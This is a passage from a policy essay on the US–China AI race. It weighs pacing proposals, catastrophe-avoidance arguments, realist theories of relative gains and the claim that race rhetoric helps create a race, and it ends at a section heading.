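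Whether that is a good trade depends on how useful the earlier time would have been. Anyone who agrees with Amodei about the models of 2023 will probably accept it, because six months with advanced models to study may be worth more than three extra months without them, but someone who thinks that laws and international agreements are the bottleneck probably won't. Part of Amodei's case for a lead, in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, was his worry that nothing would stop the United States and China from both pressing on if they were neck and neck.

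The same dependence on the leader can support the case for slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Following lets them train on the output of American models, copy methods that American companies have already proven, and pick up leaked ideas.

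If American companies held back each new model for another six months of testing, their Chinese competitors would have fewer new models to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or even widen. Limits on computing power or on using AI for AI research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. In the nine-month example, pausing might itself give the leader some of the missing three months. These are one analyst's estimates, and Chinese developers could still learn from models the Americans had already released. But the estimates suggest that the leader can pause for longer than its lead in months without being overtaken.

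### Who counts as the careful side

The strategy also fails if the leading developer is no more careful than its rivals, and developers are poor judges of their own care. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues left OpenAI because they did not feel its leaders were taking these issues seriously. Altman, who heads OpenAI, made his own case for democratic leadership. If every developer believes it is the careful one and treats that as a reason to race, they will all race.

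The difference in conduct is also less clear than the argument requires. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents than the attack on Hugging Face had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

His answer is to have outside evaluators, embedded in a company, examine how it trains its models and report incidents, so that the public would not have to take the leading company's word that it is being careful. This could work between American companies, but it would do less to reassure a Chinese official, who would first have to trust the evaluators.

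In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions Amodei's motives, noting that his company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. If everyone slows down equally, whoever is in front stays there. Amodei presents this as an advantage of his plan, which he says would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company that cared only about staying first could make the same proposal, though that doesn't make Amodei's fear of catastrophe insincere.

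### How China answered

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about it. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). He also called on all parties to promote the "open and inclusive development of AI" (Xinhua, 2026, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*).

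State newspapers were blunter. Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* reports that the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at preserving American hegemony and shutting China out of AI governance. China Daily thought the American companies wanted to slow China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* also quotes China Daily's complaint that treating AI as a zero-sum race makes it harder to cooperate on the risks.

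The charge that Amodei wanted to shut China out is hard to reconcile with his essay, in which he said that global pacing would require cooperation with China. The charge of containment is fairer, since he did ask for restrictions intended to keep China behind. A Chinese official would have other reasons to doubt that the lead was only for safety. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported that in January 2026 Amodei had urged democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Chinese leaders have little reason to see an American lead as harmless if its advocates also hope to use it to undermine their government.

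Chinese officials describe a similar danger, with the countries reversed. The day before Guo spoke, China's state security chief, Chen Yixin, published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. He warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

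Supporters of a lead can reply that China would compete whatever Americans wrote. Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, but even he agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. The angry exchange also didn't prevent all cooperation. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese statements are good evidence that officials and state media saw a safety lead as a bid for dominance, or wanted to portray it as one, but they don't show that any Chinese developer sped up as a result.

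The New Indian Express criticizes Amodei on more practical grounds for asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if export controls slow China more than the United States slows itself. But using the race model by Roussel and colleagues, the newspaper argues that a laggard stops trying to overtake a paused leader when its own fear of catastrophe rises, and that cutting its chip supply doesn't have that effect. If so, a leader that wants China to wait for the missing three months would do better to share evidence of the danger.

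### Whether the leader will spend its lead

A leader with enough time to wait may still decide not to, because a lead is valuable in other ways. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy a competitor's safety practices to avoid losing recruits and customers to it. He says this works better when the company setting the example is in front. A leader may therefore lose influence over safety, as well as revenue, with every month it waits. It also can't be sure where the danger point is, so it can always argue for saving its lead for a more dangerous moment later.

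In November Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. TheZvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain why the company would recognise this and then act on it.

One solution is to commit the leader to waiting in advance. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, about a quarter of a six-month lead, but a voluntary delay doesn't bind competitors. Amodei also wants legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successor. Such a law would also bind the domestic rival two months behind, though 90 days is only a third of a nine-month task. His proposed mandatory safety thresholds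 come closer to what the task requires, because companies would have to meet them before advancing their models further, however long that took.

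## Avoiding catastrophe as the goal, whoever leads

Some people think a lead in AI is worth nothing until developers know how to control what they are building. If the winner's system escapes control, the winner and its rivals all lose everything they raced for. They conclude that governments should aim to avoid that outcome and stop worrying about who finishes first. This view goes further than that of Amodei, who wants to slow down but also wants democracies to stay ahead.

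The argument is simplest if loss of control is certain, because building the system before a rival does would only bring the disaster forward. If there is some chance of keeping control, finishing first may be worth something, and the argument depends on how large that chance is and how bad it would be to lose the race.

### Two public statements

The heads of the leading AI companies have endorsed this goal in general terms. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023) states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

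The statement includes no specific proposals. Altman signed it 14 months before he wrote his op-ed in favour of a democratic lead. He could consistently hold both views if he thought a democratic lead was the best protection against extinction.

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 goes further, asking for a conditional ban on superintelligence. Over 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They include Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

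The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but this goes beyond the poll result, because someone can want more regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

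### The argument that a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman try to persuade people who favour racing by accepting their assumptions. Katzke and Futerman reason as follows:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, its abilities would have to grow very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence.
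2. Governments understand this and put their own survival first.
3. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the Americans finished.
4. A system that could defeat the world's armies could also defeat the state that built it. If its abilities grew as suddenly as the first step requires, researchers would have little time to develop ways of controlling it.
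5. Even an obedient system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home, which would make a coup much easier.
6. Each government would therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, which makes the situation a trust dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might escape the danger of war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might keep its project secret, but it would be hard to hide the data centres and their energy use, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. China might hold off from attacking because it thought it could win the race, but that would require a very close race, in which neither side had time for safety.

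A country has to avoid all of these dangers to win. Suppose the United States had an 80% chance of avoiding war, a 90% chance of keeping control of its system and an 80% chance of remaining a democracy afterwards. Its chance of the victory that supporters of a race have in mind would be only about 58%, the product of these made-up figures.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that governments could hold back without being certain that their rivals were doing the same. In their game, the payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for being left behind. If q is the probability that its rival holds back, a government expects 10q from holding back and 1 + q from racing, so it should hold back if q is more than about 11%. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 used earlier to illustrate a trust dilemma, q would have to be more than two-thirds.

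The low figure comes from assuming that a lone racer gains very little. A government confident of surviving all three dangers might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. That would make the game a prisoner's dilemma, and a study by RAND, an American research organisation, finds that it could be one.

Verification may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They rely on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military technology from civilian and when the technology is not widely used in the economy. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but think a superintelligence project would stand out because of its huge data centres. Their argument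 is less convincing if companies build superintelligence by improving their commercial models, since inspectors would see the same buildings and chips whether a company was building superintelligence or an ordinary commercial model.

Another contributor to the collection, James Fearon, doubts the first step of the argument. He thinks even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal, partly because nobody could test such an attack realistically and partly because the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. But in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that losing is much less frightening if the winner can't dominate everyone else. A researcher at Convergence Analysis who posts as Mateusz adds that a race for an unattainable advantage could still leave both countries worse off, in an armed standoff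 like the Cold War.

### Whether speed helps a selfish developer

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues that going fast may be a mistake even for a developer that cares only about itself. She wrote in Time in 2023 that a country in an ordinary arms race can at least hope to get ahead and win, whereas in AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because Bob might sprint and he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob.

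Grace lists several factors that determine whether a developer benefits from moving fast, including how much safety it gains by slowing down and how bad it is to come second. In a made-up example of how these factors interact, a developer has a more reckless rival, and whichever finishes first decides what happens to both.

| | Developer sprints | Developer goes carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it finishes first | 80% | 50% |
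| Chance of disaster if it does | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of disaster if the rival finishes first | 40% | 40% |
| Overall chance of disaster | 32% | 25% |
| Overall chance that the rival wins safely | 12% | 30% |

Going carefully is safer in this example, even though the reckless rival finishes first more often. But if slowing down cut the developer's own risk only from 30% to 25%, the overall risk would be 32.5%, slightly higher than if it had sprinted. The example supports Grace's claim that speed is not clearly good, but it doesn't show that speed is bad.

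The choice also depends on enmity (e), or how bad the rival's safe victory is compared with disaster. The expected loss is 0.32 + 0.12e from sprinting and 0.25 + 0.30e from going carefully, so sprinting is better if e is more than about 0.39.

People often answer Grace by pointing out that the companies obviously are racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) replies that what people are doing may not be in their interest. Chess champions can play chess as hard as they like, but it won't help them if all the prizes are for checkers. She compares the situation to cities that each hurry to pull a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether it holds treasure or enemy soldiers.

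The distinction matters because developers use the race to justify putting other people at risk and to argue that trying to coordinate is pointless. Both arguments require that speed really is an advantage. Grace acknowledges that it may benefit researchers and investors who want fame and fortune, even when it is bad for everyone else. Showing that a race is bad for society may therefore not be enough to stop the people taking part in it.

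### Preparing to survive the transition

A third version of the argument comes from American defence analysis. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster first, however AI develops. They recommend making the US AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, neither of which requires a treaty or a slowdown. The strategy is inspired by developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

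Their RAND colleague Mazarr makes a similar proposal in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and explains its Cold War logic. Each superpower could retaliate even after a surprise attack, so neither could expect to gain by striking first. He would apply this to AI by dispersing and protecting data centres, and by having the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. These measures are meant to make governments less afraid of a rival's progress, and so less likely to start a war over it.

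The strategy is more practical than a treaty because the United States could carry out most of it alone. But Frelinger and Mueller are mainly concerned with conflict and aggression, and a well-defended data centre offers little protection from an uncontrolled system running inside it. Mazarr's plan does include work on alignment and control. He also says the United States must not fall decisively behind, so relative position still matters to him, but only as a minimum to maintain. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and a sudden arrival would make his plan much harder to sustain.

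### The likelihood of losing control

The case for putting catastrophe first is much weaker if loss of control is unlikely. If all the chances of disaster in the sprinting example were ten times smaller, going carefully would still be safer, with a 2.5% chance of disaster compared with 3.2%. But sprinting would be the better choice if enmity were more than about 0.02, so a government that believed the risks were this low would race to prevent even a mild form of foreign dominance.

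Participants in RAND crisis exercises divided in much the same way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which China launched a $200 billion programme to achieve artificial general intelligence within a year. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or countering China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. The exercises suggest that people who see the rivalry the same way can want opposite policies because they disagree about the technology, though they don't show that either belief caused the recommendations.

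Nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger. When Grace surveyed more than 550 AI researchers in 2022, nearly half thought there was at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence, which did not yet exist, would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond to this uncertainty by arguing that loss of control is only one of several dangers. The others are:

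- someone using an obedient system to dominate the world;
- a war to stop a rival from getting AI first;
- a series of smaller disruptions that eventually brings society down;
- a gradual transfer of power from people to AI.

Doubting one of these gives little reason to doubt the rest. If the five were independent and each had a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Slowing down would probably reduce some of these risks more than others, since people could gradually hand over power at almost any pace of AI development.

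### Domination as a form of catastrophe

Someone whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe, and who counts only extinction as one, has no reason to prefer a free world to a permanent dictatorship. Aschenbrenner, who wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* that "the United States must win", feared lasting Chinese rule. That possibility is a serious objection to defining catastrophe so narrowly.

The usual reply is to count domination as a catastrophe too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, and they include domination by whoever controls advanced AI. Katzke and Futerman likewise treat being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst outcomes for a state. Including domination makes the absolute criterion more reasonable, but applying it then requires considering who leads. Its supporters then differ from those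 who favor a protective lead mostly in how they estimate the risks, and in also treating domination by their own government or a company as a danger.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises a related objection from the blogger Scott Alexander that if people who care about safety slow AI down, they will mostly slow the United States, and less careful developers elsewhere will overtake it. This is a good reason to doubt a unilateral slowdown. Katzke and Futerman could accept the objection, since in a trust dilemma a government should race if it is confident that its rival will.

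Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible, and that a country can use cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, to make its opponent less likely to race. Their case weakened in September 2026, when China's government rejected calls for a slowdown. Still, a government can refuse to slow down without racing for world domination, and Mateusz found early in 2025 that Chinese leaders seemed mostly interested in particular uses of AI.

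### How much risk is acceptable

A government that aims to avoid catastrophe still has to decide how much risk to accept. *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) argues that leaders should first rule out strategies with catastrophic and irreversible risks, and only then weigh their own country's interests against other considerations. This prevents a government from accepting a large risk to everyone for a small national advantage, but it doesn't define how large a risk is too large. The limit can't be zero, because holding back also carries some risk if a rival continues.

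A limit on the risk from each new model would not be enough either. If developers released ten generations of models, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be almost 10%. The 2025 statement avoids choosing a number by requiring scientific consensus and public support. That gives people outside the companies a say, but someone would still have to decide which scientists count and how many must agree.

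People who share the goal can also disagree about speed. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that faster and more open development could make war less likely, because governments are most likely to misjudge each other during a long period of uncertainty about what their rivals have. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competitors save time by doing less safety work. Kreps's argument is about misunderstandings between governments, so it gives little reason to worry less about losing control of a system. It also depends on openness, which racing governments have strong reasons to avoid.

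## The view that rivalry between states forces attention to relative gains

Realists, one of the main schools in international relations, think a government has little choice between the two criteria. No authority above states can make them keep their promises, so a state that lets its partner gain more from a deal may later face an army paid for with the extra gain. A prudent government therefore compares its gains with its partner's, even if it would like everyone to prosper. If realists are right, leaders cannot give up the relative criterion just by announcing a different goal, because their situation would push them back to it.

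Kenneth Waltz gave the argument its best-known form in his 1979 book *Theory of International Politics*. As John Mearsheimer explains in *Reckless States and Realism*, Waltz assumed that states are the key actors in a system with no higher authority and that their primary motive is to survive. Waltz deduced that states will try to be somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals, because this improves their chances of survival, though it does not guarantee it. The states in his theory have an absolute goal, survival, and seek relative power only as a means to it.

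A partner's good intentions do not solve the problem because, as Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors. A state that trusts the current government of its partner still has to consider what a later government might do with the partner's gains.

### Grieco's formula

In 1988 Joseph Grieco expressed this concern as a formula. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes Grieco's claim that a state's fundamental goal in any relationship is to prevent others from improving their relative capabilities. Grieco wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal, U, as

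U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. He thought k was above zero even between allies.

If a state gains 3 from a deal and its partner gains 5, the state's score is 3 − 2k, so the deal is worth taking only if k is below 1.5. The size of the gains matters as well as the gap. If the two sides gained 13 and 15, the gap would still be 2, but the state would accept the deal at any k below 6.5.

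Grieco's k is on a different scale from the weight in the earlier payoff table, because his formula also gives a state extra credit for its own gains. A k of 1.5 leads to the same choices as a weight of 0.6 in the table. In his formula, a catastrophe that costs each side 100 scores −100 whatever k is, because both sides lose the same amount, but the value of a lead grows with k. At k = 40, gaining 3 while a rival gains nothing scores 123. A state with that k would prefer a gamble with equal chances of this small lead and the shared catastrophe to no change.

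Lieshout shows that the formula allows more cooperation than Grieco's own description of it does. Grieco wrote that a state will refuse to cooperate if its partner gains relatively more, even when its own absolute gains are large. But a state with a k of 0.7 that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 has a score of 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25), or 0.5, so it should accept. Whether relative gains prevent cooperation therefore depends on the size of k, which the absence of a world government does not determine.

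Lieshout's other objection is that Grieco ignores what happens if a state refuses to cooperate. A state may dislike an alliance that benefits its ally far more, but still join because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. Lieshout also mentions the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would rather lose face by swerving than crash. A state with k = 2 scores the 3-and-5 deal at −1, so it would turn the deal down if refusing did it no harm, but would accept if the alternative was a crash that gave each side −100. Even a state that cares strongly about relative gains can therefore have good reason to cooperate to avoid a disaster, provided it believes that refusing would lead to one.

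States do sometimes accept the smaller share of the gains. In 1993 India agreed to respect a border that China had largely imposed after their 1962 conflict. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* counts the agreement as a relative loss for India, regardless of any goodwill that followed.

### The effect of more rivals

Duncan Snidal found in 1991 that relative gains matter less when there are more than two competitors. This is because when two states make a deal, one may fall behind the other, but both move ahead of every state that stayed out. The table extends the 3-and-5 deal by comparing each state's gain with the average gain of all the others. States outside the deal gain nothing.

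| Number of states | Average gain of the others | Score of the state that gains 3 | Score of a state outside the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 − 2k | n/a |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 + 0.5k | −4k |
| 6 | 1 | 3 + 2k | −1.6k |

A high k prevents the deal when there are only two states. If there is even one bystander, the state that gains 3 does better than average and should accept the deal whatever its k is. Concern with relative position then favours cooperation, because others may make the deal without a state that refuses.

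The result is less reassuring if a state's partner in the deal is a rival it fears much more than the rest. The other states then hardly matter to it, and the limit on k moves back towards 1.5. Grieco disputed Snidal's assumptions in 1993, and Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect shrinks as the number of states grows. More states also make the gains harder to calculate, according to E-International Relations. A government that cannot tell who is gaining most will struggle to base its policy on relative gains.

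### The cost of using force

Powell argued in 1991 that this concern depends on the constraints states face. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* sets out the comparison with economics behind his argument. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it is a monopoly or has many competitors, and they attribute differences in its behaviour to the market it is in. Realists and their critics had instead assumed that states have different preferences from those the other side gave them, and observing how states behave could not settle a dispute about assumptions.

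In Powell's model, states care only about their own absolute gains, and the damage they suffer from fighting varies. When that damage is low enough for force to be a real option, a partner's larger gain now can become a state's absolute loss later, and cooperation breaks down. The same states can cooperate when fighting would be too damaging.

In the 3-and-5 deal, for example, the partner's extra 2 might let it win a war and seize 4 from the other state. The partner would then attack if the war cost it less than 4. That would leave the other state with −1 or worse, so it would refuse the deal. If the war would cost the partner 6, the partner would not attack, and the other state would accept the deal because it could keep its 3. An observer using Grieco's formula would infer a k above 1.5 in the first case and might infer a k of zero in the second, though the state's preferences are the same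 in both.

Some historical evidence supports this explanation. After the Napoleonic Wars, neither Britain nor Austria answered to a higher authority, but, as Jervis recounts, Britain was a politically stable island and could take a relaxed view of small wars and revolutions on the Continent. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that foreign revolutions would spread, so it claimed a right to interfere in other states' affairs. If anarchy alone produced the concern with relative position, the two countries should have been about equally worried.

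Arms can also help a state get its way in disputes without fighting. A later model in Fearon (2018), *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, includes this effect. In it, two states repeatedly decide how much to arm and whether to attack. They can agree to limit their arms, but only as long as neither would then do better by going to war. The cost of arming also makes peace less valuable to each state, so war becomes relatively more attractive and the other side has to arm more. Unlike the security dilemma in most accounts, this feedback does not depend on uncertainty about a rival's intentions. If Fearon's model describes a rivalry well, reassuring the other side about one's motives would not be enough to end it.

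### Telling defence from offence

Jervis defines the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the ways a state can make itself more secure make others less secure. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid any other country's coast and cut off its trade or colonies. British officials saw their own navy as defensive and the German navy as a means of invasion. Jervis thinks they were right about the German navy but often overlooked what the British navy could do to Germany.

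He identifies two conditions that determine how severe the dilemma is. One is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a state can protect itself without threatening its neighbours, and its choice of weapons gives them some evidence of its intentions.

The other factor is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If a state can offset $100 of its rival's offensive weapons with $50 of its own defences, and the rival responds in the same proportion, the next increases are $25 and $12.50, so the race dies down. If it takes $150 to offset $100, the next increase is $225 and the race accelerates. Jervis argues that when defence has a large enough advantage, states can feel safe with much smaller forces than their rivals have. They then have less reason to care if a partner gains more than they do.

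Leaders can misjudge the balance between offence and defence. Before 1914 most European decision-makers expected a short war that would favour the attacker, which encouraged high military spending and gave each side a reason to strike first. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis suggests that if leaders had known this in advance, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory.

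Vaynman and Volpe doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI. According to the introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems easier to tell from civilian ones. The cartel would require verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols for military systems. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid losing access to markets. But the cartel would not limit a country's lead in civilian AI, so it would help little if a company's commercial model could itself give a country a decisive advantage.

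### Wendt's reply

Alexander Wendt disagreed with realists, arguing in a 1992 article, "Anarchy Is What States Make of It", that anarchy, the absence of a world government, does not by itself make states rivals. He argued that states learn to treat each other as enemies or friends through their dealings. American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, though both are much weaker neighbours of the United States. British missiles did not frighten Americans the way Soviet missiles did.

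Powell could reply that Britain had far less to gain from attacking the United States. But that answer depends on what Britain wanted, which is what Wendt was trying to explain. Their disagreement matters to anyone hoping to end a race. On Powell's account, rivals become less concerned about relative gains when using force would harm them more or achieve less. Wendt would also expect their concern to change after they had cooperated for long enough. His argument does not imply that one friendly speech would be enough, since states with a history of hostility have reasons to distrust it.

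### What a decisive advantage from AI would change

Powell's reasoning implies that a decisive strategic advantage from superintelligence would make states extremely concerned about relative gains. If the leader could defeat its rival while losing almost nothing, the rival could not count on keeping anything it gained from cooperation. Even a state with no wish to be ahead would then have to act as if its k were very high.

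Fearon's chapter in the collection gives a reason to expect much less concern about relative gains. He argues that if AI does not enable a state to disarm a nuclear-armed rival, an economic or conventional military lead will not make it safe to invade that rival. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the issue may win even if it is weaker.

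Waltz also thought nuclear weapons had decisively changed how some states provide for their security, though he stressed that they still had to rely on themselves. Anarchy can therefore persist while k falls. But k would probably not fall to zero, because nuclear weapons do not protect everything a state values. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Still, he guesses that AI would favour defenders overall, since attackers must cross open ground under more accurate fire.

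Fearon also expects a delay between an AI system producing ideas and a military using them, because a country first has to build the factories and train the forces. The delay would give a rival time to respond, making a short lead in AI models less frightening. But a country could still gain a lasting advantage by using AI to make its arms industry far more efficient than anyone else's, so the delay might mostly lead states to compare their arms industries instead of their AI models.

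The number of competitors is less reassuring for now. The collection's editors describe the race as mainly between the United States and China, which is close to the two-sided case where Snidal found the strongest effect. More countries with advanced AI would weaken that effect, unless the United States and China still compared themselves mostly with each other. Fearon sees one common interest between them, which is keeping AI from helping terrorists make weapons of mass destruction, but he expects AI's many legitimate uses to make this extremely difficult.

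Fearon's argument reassures only leaders who believe it. Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers think AI can do, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage warns that a government expecting to lose its nuclear deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". Mueller suggests that states could reduce the temptation to attack by hardening their AI facilities, threatening retaliation, or offering rivals transparency and shared technology. Sharing technology would narrow the gap that a rival fears, but a government worried about relative losses would find this option the hardest to accept.

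## The view that talk of a race helps to cause one

Some researchers think that declaring an AI race can help to start one, because a government that is told its rival is racing may believe it and decide it has to race too.

The idea dates from soon after governments began competing openly over AI. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of describing AI as a race as well as the risks of an actual race. Either can exist without the other. Two developers might skip tests because each wrongly thinks the other is about to release a model, and two others might race hard without calling it a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the talk reflected "real shifts in strategy", as companies competed for a small pool of researchers and China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

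*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) also claims that a race makes safety precautions less likely whether it is a "mere narrative or a harsh reality". The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because better language can end a race only if the way people talk about it is helping to sustain it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, has since made the stronger claim, in his chapter "The most dangerous fiction", that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung quote him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and agree that so far only Washington seems to be spreading this story. They warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

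### How an announcement could start a race

The argument has four steps:

1. American officials announce that they are racing to build superintelligence.
2. Chinese leaders become less confident that the United States would ever hold back.
3. They spend heavily on computing power and research so as not to be left behind.
4. American officials see the spending and conclude that China was racing all along.

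The last step makes the mistake hard to detect, because a belief that was false when officials announced it may be true by the time anyone checks. According to a collection of essays from Cambridge University, covered in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, race language is powerful more because it can make itself true than because it is accurate.

An announcement could change a government's choice in the trust dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. In that game, a government should hold back only if it sees more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will hold back too. Suppose China puts that chance at 80%. It then expects 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back. If an American announcement lowers the chance to 60%, China expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though only its opinion of the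 United States has changed.

The same announcement would have no effect with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, where the threshold is only about 11%, or in a prisoner's dilemma, where China would already be racing. Talk can therefore start a race only if both sides would prefer mutual restraint and at least one is close to giving up on it.

The first announcement can also come from the other side. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, whose author has co-written a longer paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, traces American fears of losing the race back to a 2017 plan by China's State Council to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The US Defense Department's budget request for AI then rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and in October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. This suggests that Americans did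 not invent the rivalry, but it doesn't contradict Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim about superintelligence, because the plan's goal was leadership in AI generally.

### Separating the effect of talk from the effect of actions

A rise in Chinese spending after an American speech would not prove that the speech caused it. Both could be responses to the same event, such as the release of an impressive model. The speech could also have come with new export controls, which would give China a reason to build its own chips even if no American official had mentioned a race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese retaliation as a "snowball effect", which could continue through actions alone, without any talk of a race.

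Better evidence would come from private records in which Chinese officials justified a budget by citing American statements. A budget increase well above the earlier trend would also help, especially if it followed an American statement that came with no new restrictions. Laboratory experiments can change only the wording of a contest, but their participants are not governments.

In July 2025, the United States declared a race for global dominance and let Nvidia resume sales of a restricted chip to China, which came fairly close to the right conditions for testing the theory. If American rhetoric affected China more than American export controls did, China should have moved towards a race. China published the main document of its AI+ Initiative the following month. According to Transformer, the document is about spreading AI through the country's industries and mentions neither artificial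 general intelligence nor superintelligence. This is only slight evidence against the theory, since governments take many months to write such documents.

A small piece of evidence also supports the theory. The American plan appeared while Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant at one meeting said that the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's opinion about who wins arguments inside China, which might affect policy long before it affects budgets.

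### The missile gap

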